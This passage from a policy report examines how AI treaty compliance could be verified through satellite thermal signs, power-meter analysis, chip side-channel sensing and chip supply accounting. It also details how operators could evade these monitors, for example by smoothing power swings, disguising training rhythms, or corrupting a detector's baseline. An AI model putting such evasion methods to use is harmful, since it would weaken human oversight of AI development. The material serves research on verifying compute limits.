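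A state could also hide a data centre underground, under water or in an ordinary industrial building. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judge the industrial building to be the easiest option. Equipment can arrive in normal shipments, and neither the staff nor the construction work attracts attention. Industrial plants may also have their own substations and cooling towers, which would make the usual three signs much less informative.

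Builders could disguise an underground site as a mine or a civil engineering project. It would still have to release heat through vents or into water, and it might need its own power plant. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already use geophysical sensors to detect underground construction. Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful because they think concealment could suppress the signals these sensors depend on.

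Underwater sites have attracted attention because the sea absorbs their heat. Teague and colleagues examined a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw 150 to 200 MW, and estimated how much it would warm the surface:

temperature rise = heat / (heat capacity of water × current speed × cluster width × mixing depth)

If a cluster 100 metres wide released 200 MW of heat into water that mixed over a depth of 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres a second would keep the temperature rise to 0.3 °C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Most coastal currents are faster than that. In a calm lake or inlet, a 150 MW cluster could raise the temperature by about 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which might be noticeable. Researchers have used satellites to follow warm water up to 100 km from a South Korean nuclear plant, but the plant's capacity was about 5,900 MW and it released the water at the surface.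 HotSat-2 would not solve the problem, because its sensor lacks the infrared bands that scientists use to measure sea temperature accurately.

Listening for transformer hum would work only within about 5 to 20 km, which usually means inside the other state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make similar sounds.

An underwater site would be much easier to notice during construction or repairs. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a site would need. These ships carry transponders, and radar satellites can spot those that switch them off. Repairs would be a constant problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would suffer about 47 interruptions a day. The operator would need either a lot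 of spare equipment or frequent visits by ship, so Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites a less likely way to cheat than disguised or underground sites on land. Land sites may be easier to detect once they are running, but their construction is easier to hide.

Concealment could raise the detection limit considerably. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding the larger number would be difficult. At 1.7 kW per chip, that is 17 to 170 MW. A site at the top of the range could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about nine and a half months, which would violate even the most permissive of the proposed bans. The estimate is a judgement. Nobody has published a test in which analysts searched for large, deliberately hidden data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten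 describe concealment as under-investigated.

Baker and colleagues expect satellite and infrared images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. An image of unexplained cooling equipment would then be reason enough to visit, even if it did not prove a violation. They also recommend checking the design of declared data centres during construction, as inspectors do at nuclear plants, so that an owner cannot build hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

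## Electricity records and power measurements

Electricity records could reveal a data centre that looks like an ordinary factory from above, because disguising the building does not reduce the power it needs. But many lawful customers also use electricity steadily, and a state breaking a treaty could withhold the records. Power measurements are more promising at a data centre that inspectors already know about. In experiments on individual chips, software has distinguished training from other work with 97–98% accuracy, but the main study of a meter for a whole data centre used simulated data.

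### Steady loads in utility records

A data centre's electricity use hardly changes between day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use more by day. A data centre that averages 10 MW therefore uses about 240 MWh every day, including weekends. An analyst with access to a utility's records could look for such customers by dividing each one's average load by its peak load. The closer the result is to 1, the flatter the load.

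Many other customers also have flat loads. The table is based on the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Average load | Data centres worldwide | Other customers with similar loads |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| About 1 MW | No separate estimate | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
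| Above 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of mid-sized businesses in the United States alone |

The data centre counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. They were probably too low when published, because the study missed many Chinese sites and data centres that companies run for their own use, and construction since then must have increased the actual numbers. The US Energy Information Administration has also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. That average is twice the power that a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would draw.

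A long list of flat loads is still useful if the utility cooperates, because it knows each customer's address and who pays the bill. Investigators could cross off the declared data centres and visit the rest, which is feasible for the few thousand sites a country might have above 10 MW but not for millions of small businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that power records would work for finding a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, work partly at 10,000 and 1,000, and fail at 100. If the owner is actively hiding the site, they expect only partial success even at 100,000.

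### Illegal cryptocurrency mines

Illegal cryptocurrency mining is the closest existing parallel to a hidden data centre. The miners run racks of chips day and night and do not want the electricity company to notice. Some of them steal the power, which lets the company look for them with a calculation much like the mass balance used for CFC-11:

unexplained loss = electricity sent into a local line − electricity billed to its customers − normal losses in the wires

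Heat can also reveal a mine. In May 2021, police in England's West Midlands raided an industrial unit that they believed was a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected a lot of heat. They found about 100 computers mining bitcoin on an illegal connection to the grid. If each computer drew 1 to 3 kilowatts, the mine used 0.1 to 0.3 MW, far below the 10 MW at which satellite images seem able to detect one. But the police found it by accident, and one case does not show how many similar mines they miss.

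A state-run AI project would be harder to catch this way because it would not need to steal electricity. It could pay its bills in the name of a paper mill, so there would be no unexplained loss. The parallel fits a private company hiding from its own government better than a government hiding from other governments.

### On-site generation

A violator can stay out of the utility's records entirely by generating its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this fairly straightforward at any size and point out that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own generators could make it look normal.

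Generators leave other traces. A gas plant typically turns 35–40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, so a plant supplying 10 MW would burn 25 to 29 MW of gas. It would release 15 to 19 MW of waste heat on top of the 10 MW from the data centre, and the gas supplier would have a record of the fuel. A state could avoid these traces by running an unrecorded line from an existing power station.

### Why training makes power swing

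Hourly records don't show how power draw changes from one second to the next. In conventional training, thousands of chips compute in step, pausing together to exchange results, often about once a second. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new type of power supply, reports that an H100's power draw falls by 80% almost instantly during an exchange. The drop for a whole data centre is usually smaller. In one model based on published measurements, it is about 30%, which for a 38 MW run would be a swing of roughly 11 MW.

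The swings are large because the chips work in step. When groups of chips work independently, as they do when answering customers' questions, one group's peak often coincides with another's trough. A hundred independent groups therefore produce a swing only about ten times as large as one group's (the square root of 100), compared with a hundred times as large when the groups are in step. The US Department of Energy also contrasts the repeated fluctuations of AI training centres with the fairly constant demand of ordinary data centres.

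Larger drops occur when a phase of training ends. E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* describes demand at a large site falling by 300 MW within moments and returning just as suddenly. Data centre operators typically do not warn the grid company.

### What grid sensors have recorded

In July 2025, engineers at Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia, noticed power swings of 10 to 15 MW on a transmission line, repeating every 2.5 seconds. The swings had appeared after another line went out of service, so the engineers first suspected that the grid was unstable. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced the swings to one of two supply points at a 100 MW data centre. The load had been swinging before the outage too, but the outage had forced all its power through a single line.

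The case shows that a utility can trace a swing of this size to a particular building, but not that it can recognise training, because Mishra and colleagues did not establish what the data centre was computing. The swing also changed over the year, from one cycle every 1.4 seconds in mid-2024 to one every 5 seconds for much of the time after that.

The swings weakened quickly with distance until they were too faint to notice. At the next large substation they spread over several lines and transformers, and the generators at the nearest power plant showed no response. A foreign government measuring the grid from across a border would therefore have little chance of detecting them.

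Some oscillations are unrelated to the chips' work. Yazdanpanah (2025), in *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads*, reports two oscillations on the Texas grid in 2024, of about 40 MW and 50 MW. The larger one repeated 23 times a second, much too fast for ordinary training steps, and probably came from the site's power electronics.

Existing grid sensors are fast enough to record the power oscillations that training causes. Dominion's sensors reported 60 times a second, and *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), from the US national laboratory PNNL, found that sensors of this type work well for slow oscillations. More sensors are likely because grid engineers worry about blackouts. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* reports that NERC, the North American grid reliability body, issued an alert calling for fault recorders at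 large computing sites. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) wants high-resolution meters at each facility. Inspectors could use the same data if the grid operator shared it.

### Recognising training with one meter

A single meter on a data centre's supply might be enough to detect training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a method that searches for the regular rhythm of training steps:

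1. Divide five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames, and measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
2. Divide each result by the median for its frame, so that a regular rhythm stands out from general noise.
3. Find the best path through the frames, which is the one that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around too much.
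4. Raise an alarm if the path's score is higher than 99% of the scores from periods without a large training run.

The score is

score = (sum of ln(strength at the chosen frequency / median strength) − number of frequency steps moved) / number of frames

The method has to follow a path because the rhythm drifts. No training step ends until the slowest chip finishes, so one overheated chip or congested link changes the pace of the whole run. In the simulations, a simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The path-following method detected at least 96% at every level of drift. It needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so ordinary billing meters would be useless.

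Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Most made little difference. Adding random pauses hid at most 24% of the five-minute periods and made training take 2.6 times as long. Varying the amount of work in each step hid up to 73% of the periods without slowing the chips, but the model learned less from the same data. In an experiment with a very small language model, this method increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93%.

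Watching for longer improves detection. When Kimpson and colleagues combined a whole day's evidence, they caught 87% of the runs that used this disguise, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per facility. At that rate, if one facility in a thousand had a forbidden run, nearly half of the alarms would be correct. But nearly all of the runs they missed would have stayed undetected however long the inspectors watched.

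These rates come from a computer model of a data centre, and the inference part of the model has not been checked against real measurements. False alarms could be much more common in practice. Large batches of inference can produce a regular rhythm in power use, as can the circuits that control a chip's power. A facility with permission for small training runs would also set off alarms, and the method cannot measure the size of a run.

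Newer training methods could also weaken the signal. If a violator used Decoupled DiLoCo to divide a data centre into many groups of chips that do not wait for one another, each group's power use would rise and fall on its own schedule, and the swings would partly cancel out. Kimpson and colleagues did not test this kind of training.

### Smoothing the swings

A smooth load is not evidence of cheating, because data centre owners already have good reasons to remove swings in power use, which can damage equipment and destabilise the grid.

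One method is to give the chips useless work during the pauses. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that a company used on a cluster with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. The software ran continuously and could make each chip draw up to 800 extra watts, but it reduced this extra work when the training program needed the chip. According to the company's engineers, the software eliminated the power pulses caused by training and slowed the work by less than 3%.

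Energy storage also smooths power swings, without wasted calculations. EasyRider's battery-backed supply would stretch a power change that takes milliseconds to 30 seconds or more. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) recommends supercapacitors for the fastest swings, because they tolerate constant charging and discharging much better than batteries. Most data centres already have backup batteries, but these are poorly suited to smoothing. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) explains that they store only minutes of power and are not meant for repeated use of this kind, and that controlling larger, dedicated batteries well is still an open problem.

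Inspectors can counter a battery by putting the meter between it and the chips, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge at the rhythm of the training. Software smoothing is harder to counter because the chips themselves draw the extra power. A faint rhythm may still survive, since Kimpson and colleagues detected every run when they simulated a similar method. A load smooth enough for a grid engineer could still be uneven enough for a sensitive detector, but nobody appears to have tried such a detector on a cluster with this software.

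### Measurements on individual chips

Sensors closer to the chips pick up much more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. Their software learned to recognise the moment when training updates the model's weights. During the update, the chip spends most of its time moving data, so its power draw dips briefly.

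*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) instead used the chips' built-in sensors to record nine signals, including power, temperature and memory use, in 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) again used a probe on an H200, but its software was trained only on permitted work and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of cheating.

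| Experiment | Readings per second | Undisguised work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 10 million | 97% classified correctly, on AI models the software had not seen | At least 99% detected for three disguises, 48–88% for the fourth |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1 | 98.2% classified correctly | 95% on average for most unfamiliar disguises, 43% for the hardest |
| Kimpson | 200,000 | At least 99.9% of training detected | At least 99.9% detected for five disguises |

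In the experiments by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, the hardest disguise to detect was mixing inference with a training technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA trains a small add-on and leaves most of the model's weights unchanged, so each update is brief and easy to miss. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection to at least 98% by adding a rule based on the dip in power during an update. LoRA is mainly used to modify existing models, so the difficulty of detecting it matters more for limits on further training than for bans on training new models.

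The four methods of disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp tested also cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a violator would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish on time.

The results only partly carry over to other hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their software on one type of data centre chip and tested it on another, accuracy was consistently above 90%. Software trained on consumer chips was often less than 50% accurate on data centre chips. The two probe studies each used a single H200, and the AI model in Kimpson's study had only 168 million weights, about a thousandth as many as a large commercial model.

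In a day-long test, Kimpson detected all 188 hidden bursts of training, usually within about three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Training a new model with 10^24 FLOP in 100 days would occupy about 290 H100s, so inspectors could ignore most false alarms by responding only to alarms on many chips at once.

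Kimpson's method also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. The software sets its alarm threshold so that 5% of those recordings would exceed it. If the operator secretly trains a model during slightly more than 5% of the recording time, the threshold rises to the level of training. In the experiment, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of permitted work reduced detection of one form of disguised training from 100% to zero. The monitor raised no alarms on permitted work either, so inspectors would have had no sign that it had failed.

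### How much computing took place

Most of the proposed treaties limit the amount of training, so inspectors would also want to know how many operations a facility carried out. Total electricity use is a poor guide. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work an operator could fit within a plausible electricity bill:

hidden work = (declared work × (highest − lowest energy per operation) + uncertainty about idle energy) / energy per hidden operation

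On Nvidia's A100, the energy for one 16-bit operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because some numbers make more transistors switch than others. An operator could do the declared work with numbers that require less energy, claim to have used numbers that require more, and use the difference to run hidden 8-bit operations at 0.51 picojoules each.

Suppose the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity. The difference in energy then allows hidden work equal to 0.42 × 1.09 / 0.51 = 90% of capacity, and uncertainty about idle power adds 26%. The total can reach 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity because the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast. This is a theoretical worst case, and Kimpson and colleagues hid 41% when they tried the trick on a real chip.

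The hidden operations that use the least power multiply zeros, which is useless for AI. The limit falls to about 6% if inspectors assume that the hidden work resembles a real language model and repeat the declared work on their own chips. They would also need to know how fast the operator's chips were running and that the chips were never idle and cold. No method for reliably checking the chips' speed is ready. Even 6% would be a lot of hidden computing at the biggest sites. If the same figure applied to Colossus 2, which has the capacity of about 1.1 million H100s, hidden work could use the equivalent of about 65,000 H100s, more than twice as many as a run of 10^26 FLOP needs over 100 days.

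### Who has to cooperate

All of these measurements need some cooperation, and the most informative ones need the most.

| Measurement | Who has to cooperate | Effect of on-site generation |
|---|---|---|
| Utility records | Electricity company, and the state if it controls the company | Load is missing from the records |
| Grid sensors | Grid operator | Swings vanish if the site is off the grid |
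| Meter on a facility's supply | Owner, who has to let inspectors install and protect it | Inspectors must meter the generators as well |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | Owner, who has to give access to the servers | None |
| Sensors built into the chip | Owner and chip maker, because the readings must be tamper-proof | None |

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that classifying a state's computing from its power use would probably be difficult, but that temporary access to the code could make it feasible by giving inspectors correctly labelled examples. Later experiments support that view for individual chips. An inspector with access to every server could also count the chips and ask for the computing logs, so a power probe would mainly be used to check whether the logs were true.

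## Chip supply records: counting what was made and what is missing

A violator that hides its building and electricity use still has to obtain chips. Only a handful of companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count how many exist and ask where they all are. Public records are far from good enough for this, because they leave around a million H100-equivalents without a known owner. Those chips could complete a training run of about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Every proposed ban with a numerical limit would forbid a run of that size.

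### The chip balance

Counting chips is another kind of mass balance, the method that revealed the new CFC-11 emissions:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips located − chips retired

A chip counts as located if someone has confirmed where it is, whether in a data centre, a warehouse or a lorry. Retired chips have failed or been scrapped. Scientists can estimate how fast CFC-11 breaks down in the atmosphere, but chips have no fixed lifetime. An owner could report chips as scrapped and keep using them, so inspectors would have to watch the chips being destroyed.

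Unlike gas, chips can carry individual serial numbers, so investigators can draw up a balance for a single company or shipment as well as for the world. The world balance is much less precise because, like the CFC-11 bank, it is a small difference between large totals. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A 1% error in that figure is 202,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

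### Why production is the easy part

Koopmanschap and Barten list the bottlenecks in the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

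Inspectors could count at several of these points and compare the results. If a chip designer reported a million chips but had bought packaging and memory for 1.1 million, it would have to explain the difference. Packaging and memory limited chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. They are the best places to count because nobody could have made many extra chips without them.

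No one publishes factory counts of this kind, so Epoch AI works mainly from sales revenue and average prices. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia, which it can check against the company's own statements about shipments, and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's chips at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The width of that interval, 1.4 million, is larger than most estimates of all the chips ever smuggled to China. TSMC's order books would presumably resolve this uncertainty if a treaty required the company to open them.

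China's own production would be harder to check from outside. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of new AI computing power in China, so a balance that covered only TSMC and its customers would miss a growing share of Chinese capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. They doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because such plants are too large and complex.

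### A known owner is not a known location

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to named companies. These figures are in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is lower. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the 20.2 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The rest of the 15.7 million belongs to the cloud company CoreWeave, with about 850,000, and xAI, with about 550,000.

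Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, firms such as Tesla, and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this too, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. That figure is a judgement and could be far too high or too low.

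The "traced" figure of 15.7 million is also an estimate, because Epoch AI does not follow individual chips. Nvidia discloses that its largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. CoreWeave is one of the best-documented owners because it has to file reports with the US financial regulator. Epoch AI estimated its installed capacity at 781,000 H100-equivalents from those reports and at 734,000 from its electricity supply. A 6% difference is small by the standards of market research, but the 47,000 H100-equivalents it represents would be enough for a training run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

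Ownership records often give little indication of where chips are or who is using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover location, and notes that companies often build data centres outside their home country. Owners also rent chips to others. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very few of the chips they used when Epoch AI compiled its figures. A sales record might therefore lead inspectors to a company's head office when the chips are on another continent and being used by a third party. Epoch AI's satellite survey records locations, but it covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

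Delays between sale and operation can also make chips look missing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, only about 16 million were running, assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to operation. The other 4 million were with server assemblers, in transit or in unfinished halls. Comparing sales with working data centres would wrongly count these as missing, and they are about six times the central estimate for chips smuggled into China.

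### How many chips have reached China illegally

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2025. The chips diverted to Chinese buyers are the best real test of how well outsiders can account for missing chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

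The estimate combines two calculations. One starts where chips leave the lawful market. Epoch AI collected alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled it up for cases that nobody had discovered:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China / detection rate

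A rough calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the alleged Supermicro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips did. Using the midpoint of each range reduces the total to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Applying Epoch AI's general discount of about 20% for inaccurate reporting leaves roughly 150,000.

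| Assumed detection rate | Smuggled H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate in the rough version gives nearly the same interval, so that assumption accounts for most of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10–80% for the detection rate, with a median of 25%. A footnote puts the top of the range at 60%, which would raise the lowest figure in the table to about 250,000.

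Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on studies of tax evasion, where authorities catch about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they catch 33%. It argues that chip smuggling is more like these crimes than like drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. This comparison is reasonable for commercial smugglers, but a state agency buying for a secret project might leave much less evidence.

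The other calculation multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, with most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. This gives an estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Journalists could count the sellers because reselling the chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise openly. Dealers would presumably stop advertising openly under a treaty that China had signed.

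Epoch AI averaged the simulated results of the two calculations, giving more weight to the first. This narrowed the interval, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent. Both calculations use some of the same cases and press reports, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Two earlier estimates were lower. One, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, covered 2024. The other, by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their work to 2025. The table gives all the estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals.

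| Period | Earlier estimates | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The estimates are closer when counted in physical chips, at 378,000 and 466,000 for the two years. Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were recent models, and that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The broad agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its grey-market model from CNAS.

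### Supermicro: a scheme that ran for more than two years

Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. One was a co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw. The scheme began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), so about 29 months passed before the public learned of it, long enough for eight consecutive 100-day training runs. The US government had known for some time, since it had already held shipments to the buyer.

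On paper, the buyer was a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say it had nowhere to store or use so many servers, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Surveillance footage allegedly shows two of the conspirators preparing for inspections by using a hair dryer to remove serial-number labels and sticking them on dummy servers (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). An inspector who only checked labels against a list would have found nothing wrong.

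Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Constantin (2026) notes in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges, and Patel reports that the trial has moved to March 2027. It is therefore well established that a scheme existed, but Liaw's part in it is only alleged.

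The number of chips that reached China is also uncertain. The indictment gives a specific figure only for April and May 2025, alleging that $510 million worth of servers arrived in those two months. At Epoch AI's conversion rate for this case, that is about 29,000 H100-equivalents, just enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days.

Other investigations have since implicated people inside the supply chain. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, with illegally exporting AI servers to mainland China, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

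### Megaspeed: a balance that does not add up

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is under suspicion partly because it reportedly imported more chips than were found at its sites. Epoch AI quotes press reports that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but that Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 are mostly Blackwell chips, with the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

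A gap like this can have innocent causes, such as chips in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Investigators have not publicly settled the question in two years of trying. The sequence of events comes from The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) and later reports:

- In 2024, the US Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation.
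- In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person.
- In early 2026, Indonesian police searched a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request and found empty server racks but no AI chips, as Soeriaatmadja (2026) reported in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*.
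- On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist.

The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed over a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had taken place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Singapore questioned Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, and found no basis for prosecution, but it is still investigating the company, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If outsiders can check the census, it could show whether any chips are missing.

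*Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (Radar Digital, 2026), published two days later, reports that the server maker Gigabyte traced a system of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia. Neither report establishes that the chips were among Megaspeed's missing 50,000. The Gigabyte case shows that manufacturers' records can link a chip to its first buyer once somebody has found the chip, but those records could not have revealed that the system was in Shanghai.

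### The gap as a detection limit

At the speed assumed earlier, one H100-equivalent does about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. The table multiplies this by several estimates of the number of missing chips and compares the results with the strictest and most permissive bans.

| Source of estimate | H100-equivalents | Largest run in 100 days | Compared with 10^24 ban | Compared with 10^27 ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
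| Smuggled to China, low end | 290,000 | 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP | 1,000 times | Equal |
| Smuggled to China, central | 660,000 | 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 2,300 times | 2.3 times |
| No known owner | 1,000,000 | 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 3,500 times | 3.5 times |
| Smuggled to China, high end | 1,600,000 | 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 5,500 times | 5.5 times |

Some smuggled chips are also among those with no known owner, so adding the two totals would count them twice. Epoch AI assumes that the largest American owners' chips are where they should be, and that smuggled chips mostly passed through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies. Many smuggled chips are therefore already included in the 3.36 million in the "other" group.

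With public records alone, chip accounting has a detection limit of roughly 2 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP, so it could not rule out a violation of even the most permissive ban. This limit assumes the worst case, in which one violator controls all the missing chips. In reality, smuggled chips are spread among many Chinese buyers. If someone gathered 660,000 H100s in one place, the chips would draw about 860 MW on average, which would be very hard to hide.

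The strictest ban has a different problem, which is that a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 290 H100s for 100 days. One Chinese dealer told the *New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, so a single ordinary grey-market purchase could be enough. To notice that 290 H100s were missing, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.0014% of the world's stock. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, they would have to account for all but 1.4%, which is demanding but conceivable.

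The task also grows with the industry. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. If the same percentage goes missing each year, the amount missing grows just as fast.

### Registries and location checks

Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of where chips are. In the system they describe, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. The authorities would normally refuse any transfer out of the system. Thieves could still take chips in transit, but investigators would know which chips were taken and when.

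A registry would do little about chips that are already missing, since their owners would not declare them. But it would stop more chips from going missing, and the existing missing chips would matter less as they broke down and newer chips outperformed them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to matter mainly when a treaty begins.

Inspectors would not have to check every registered chip. If a share q of an owner's chips is missing, n random checks have this chance of finding at least one gap:

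chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose a company with 100,000 chips has secretly moved 1,000 of them. Then q is 1%, and 300 checks would have a 95% chance of exposing the loss. If it had moved only 290, inspectors would need about 1,000 checks for the same chance. Either number of checks is feasible, but the formula assumes that a check cannot be fooled. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case show that reading labels is not enough, so an inspector would have to switch each chip on and make it prove its identity.

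Software could do this remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = reply time × signal speed / 2

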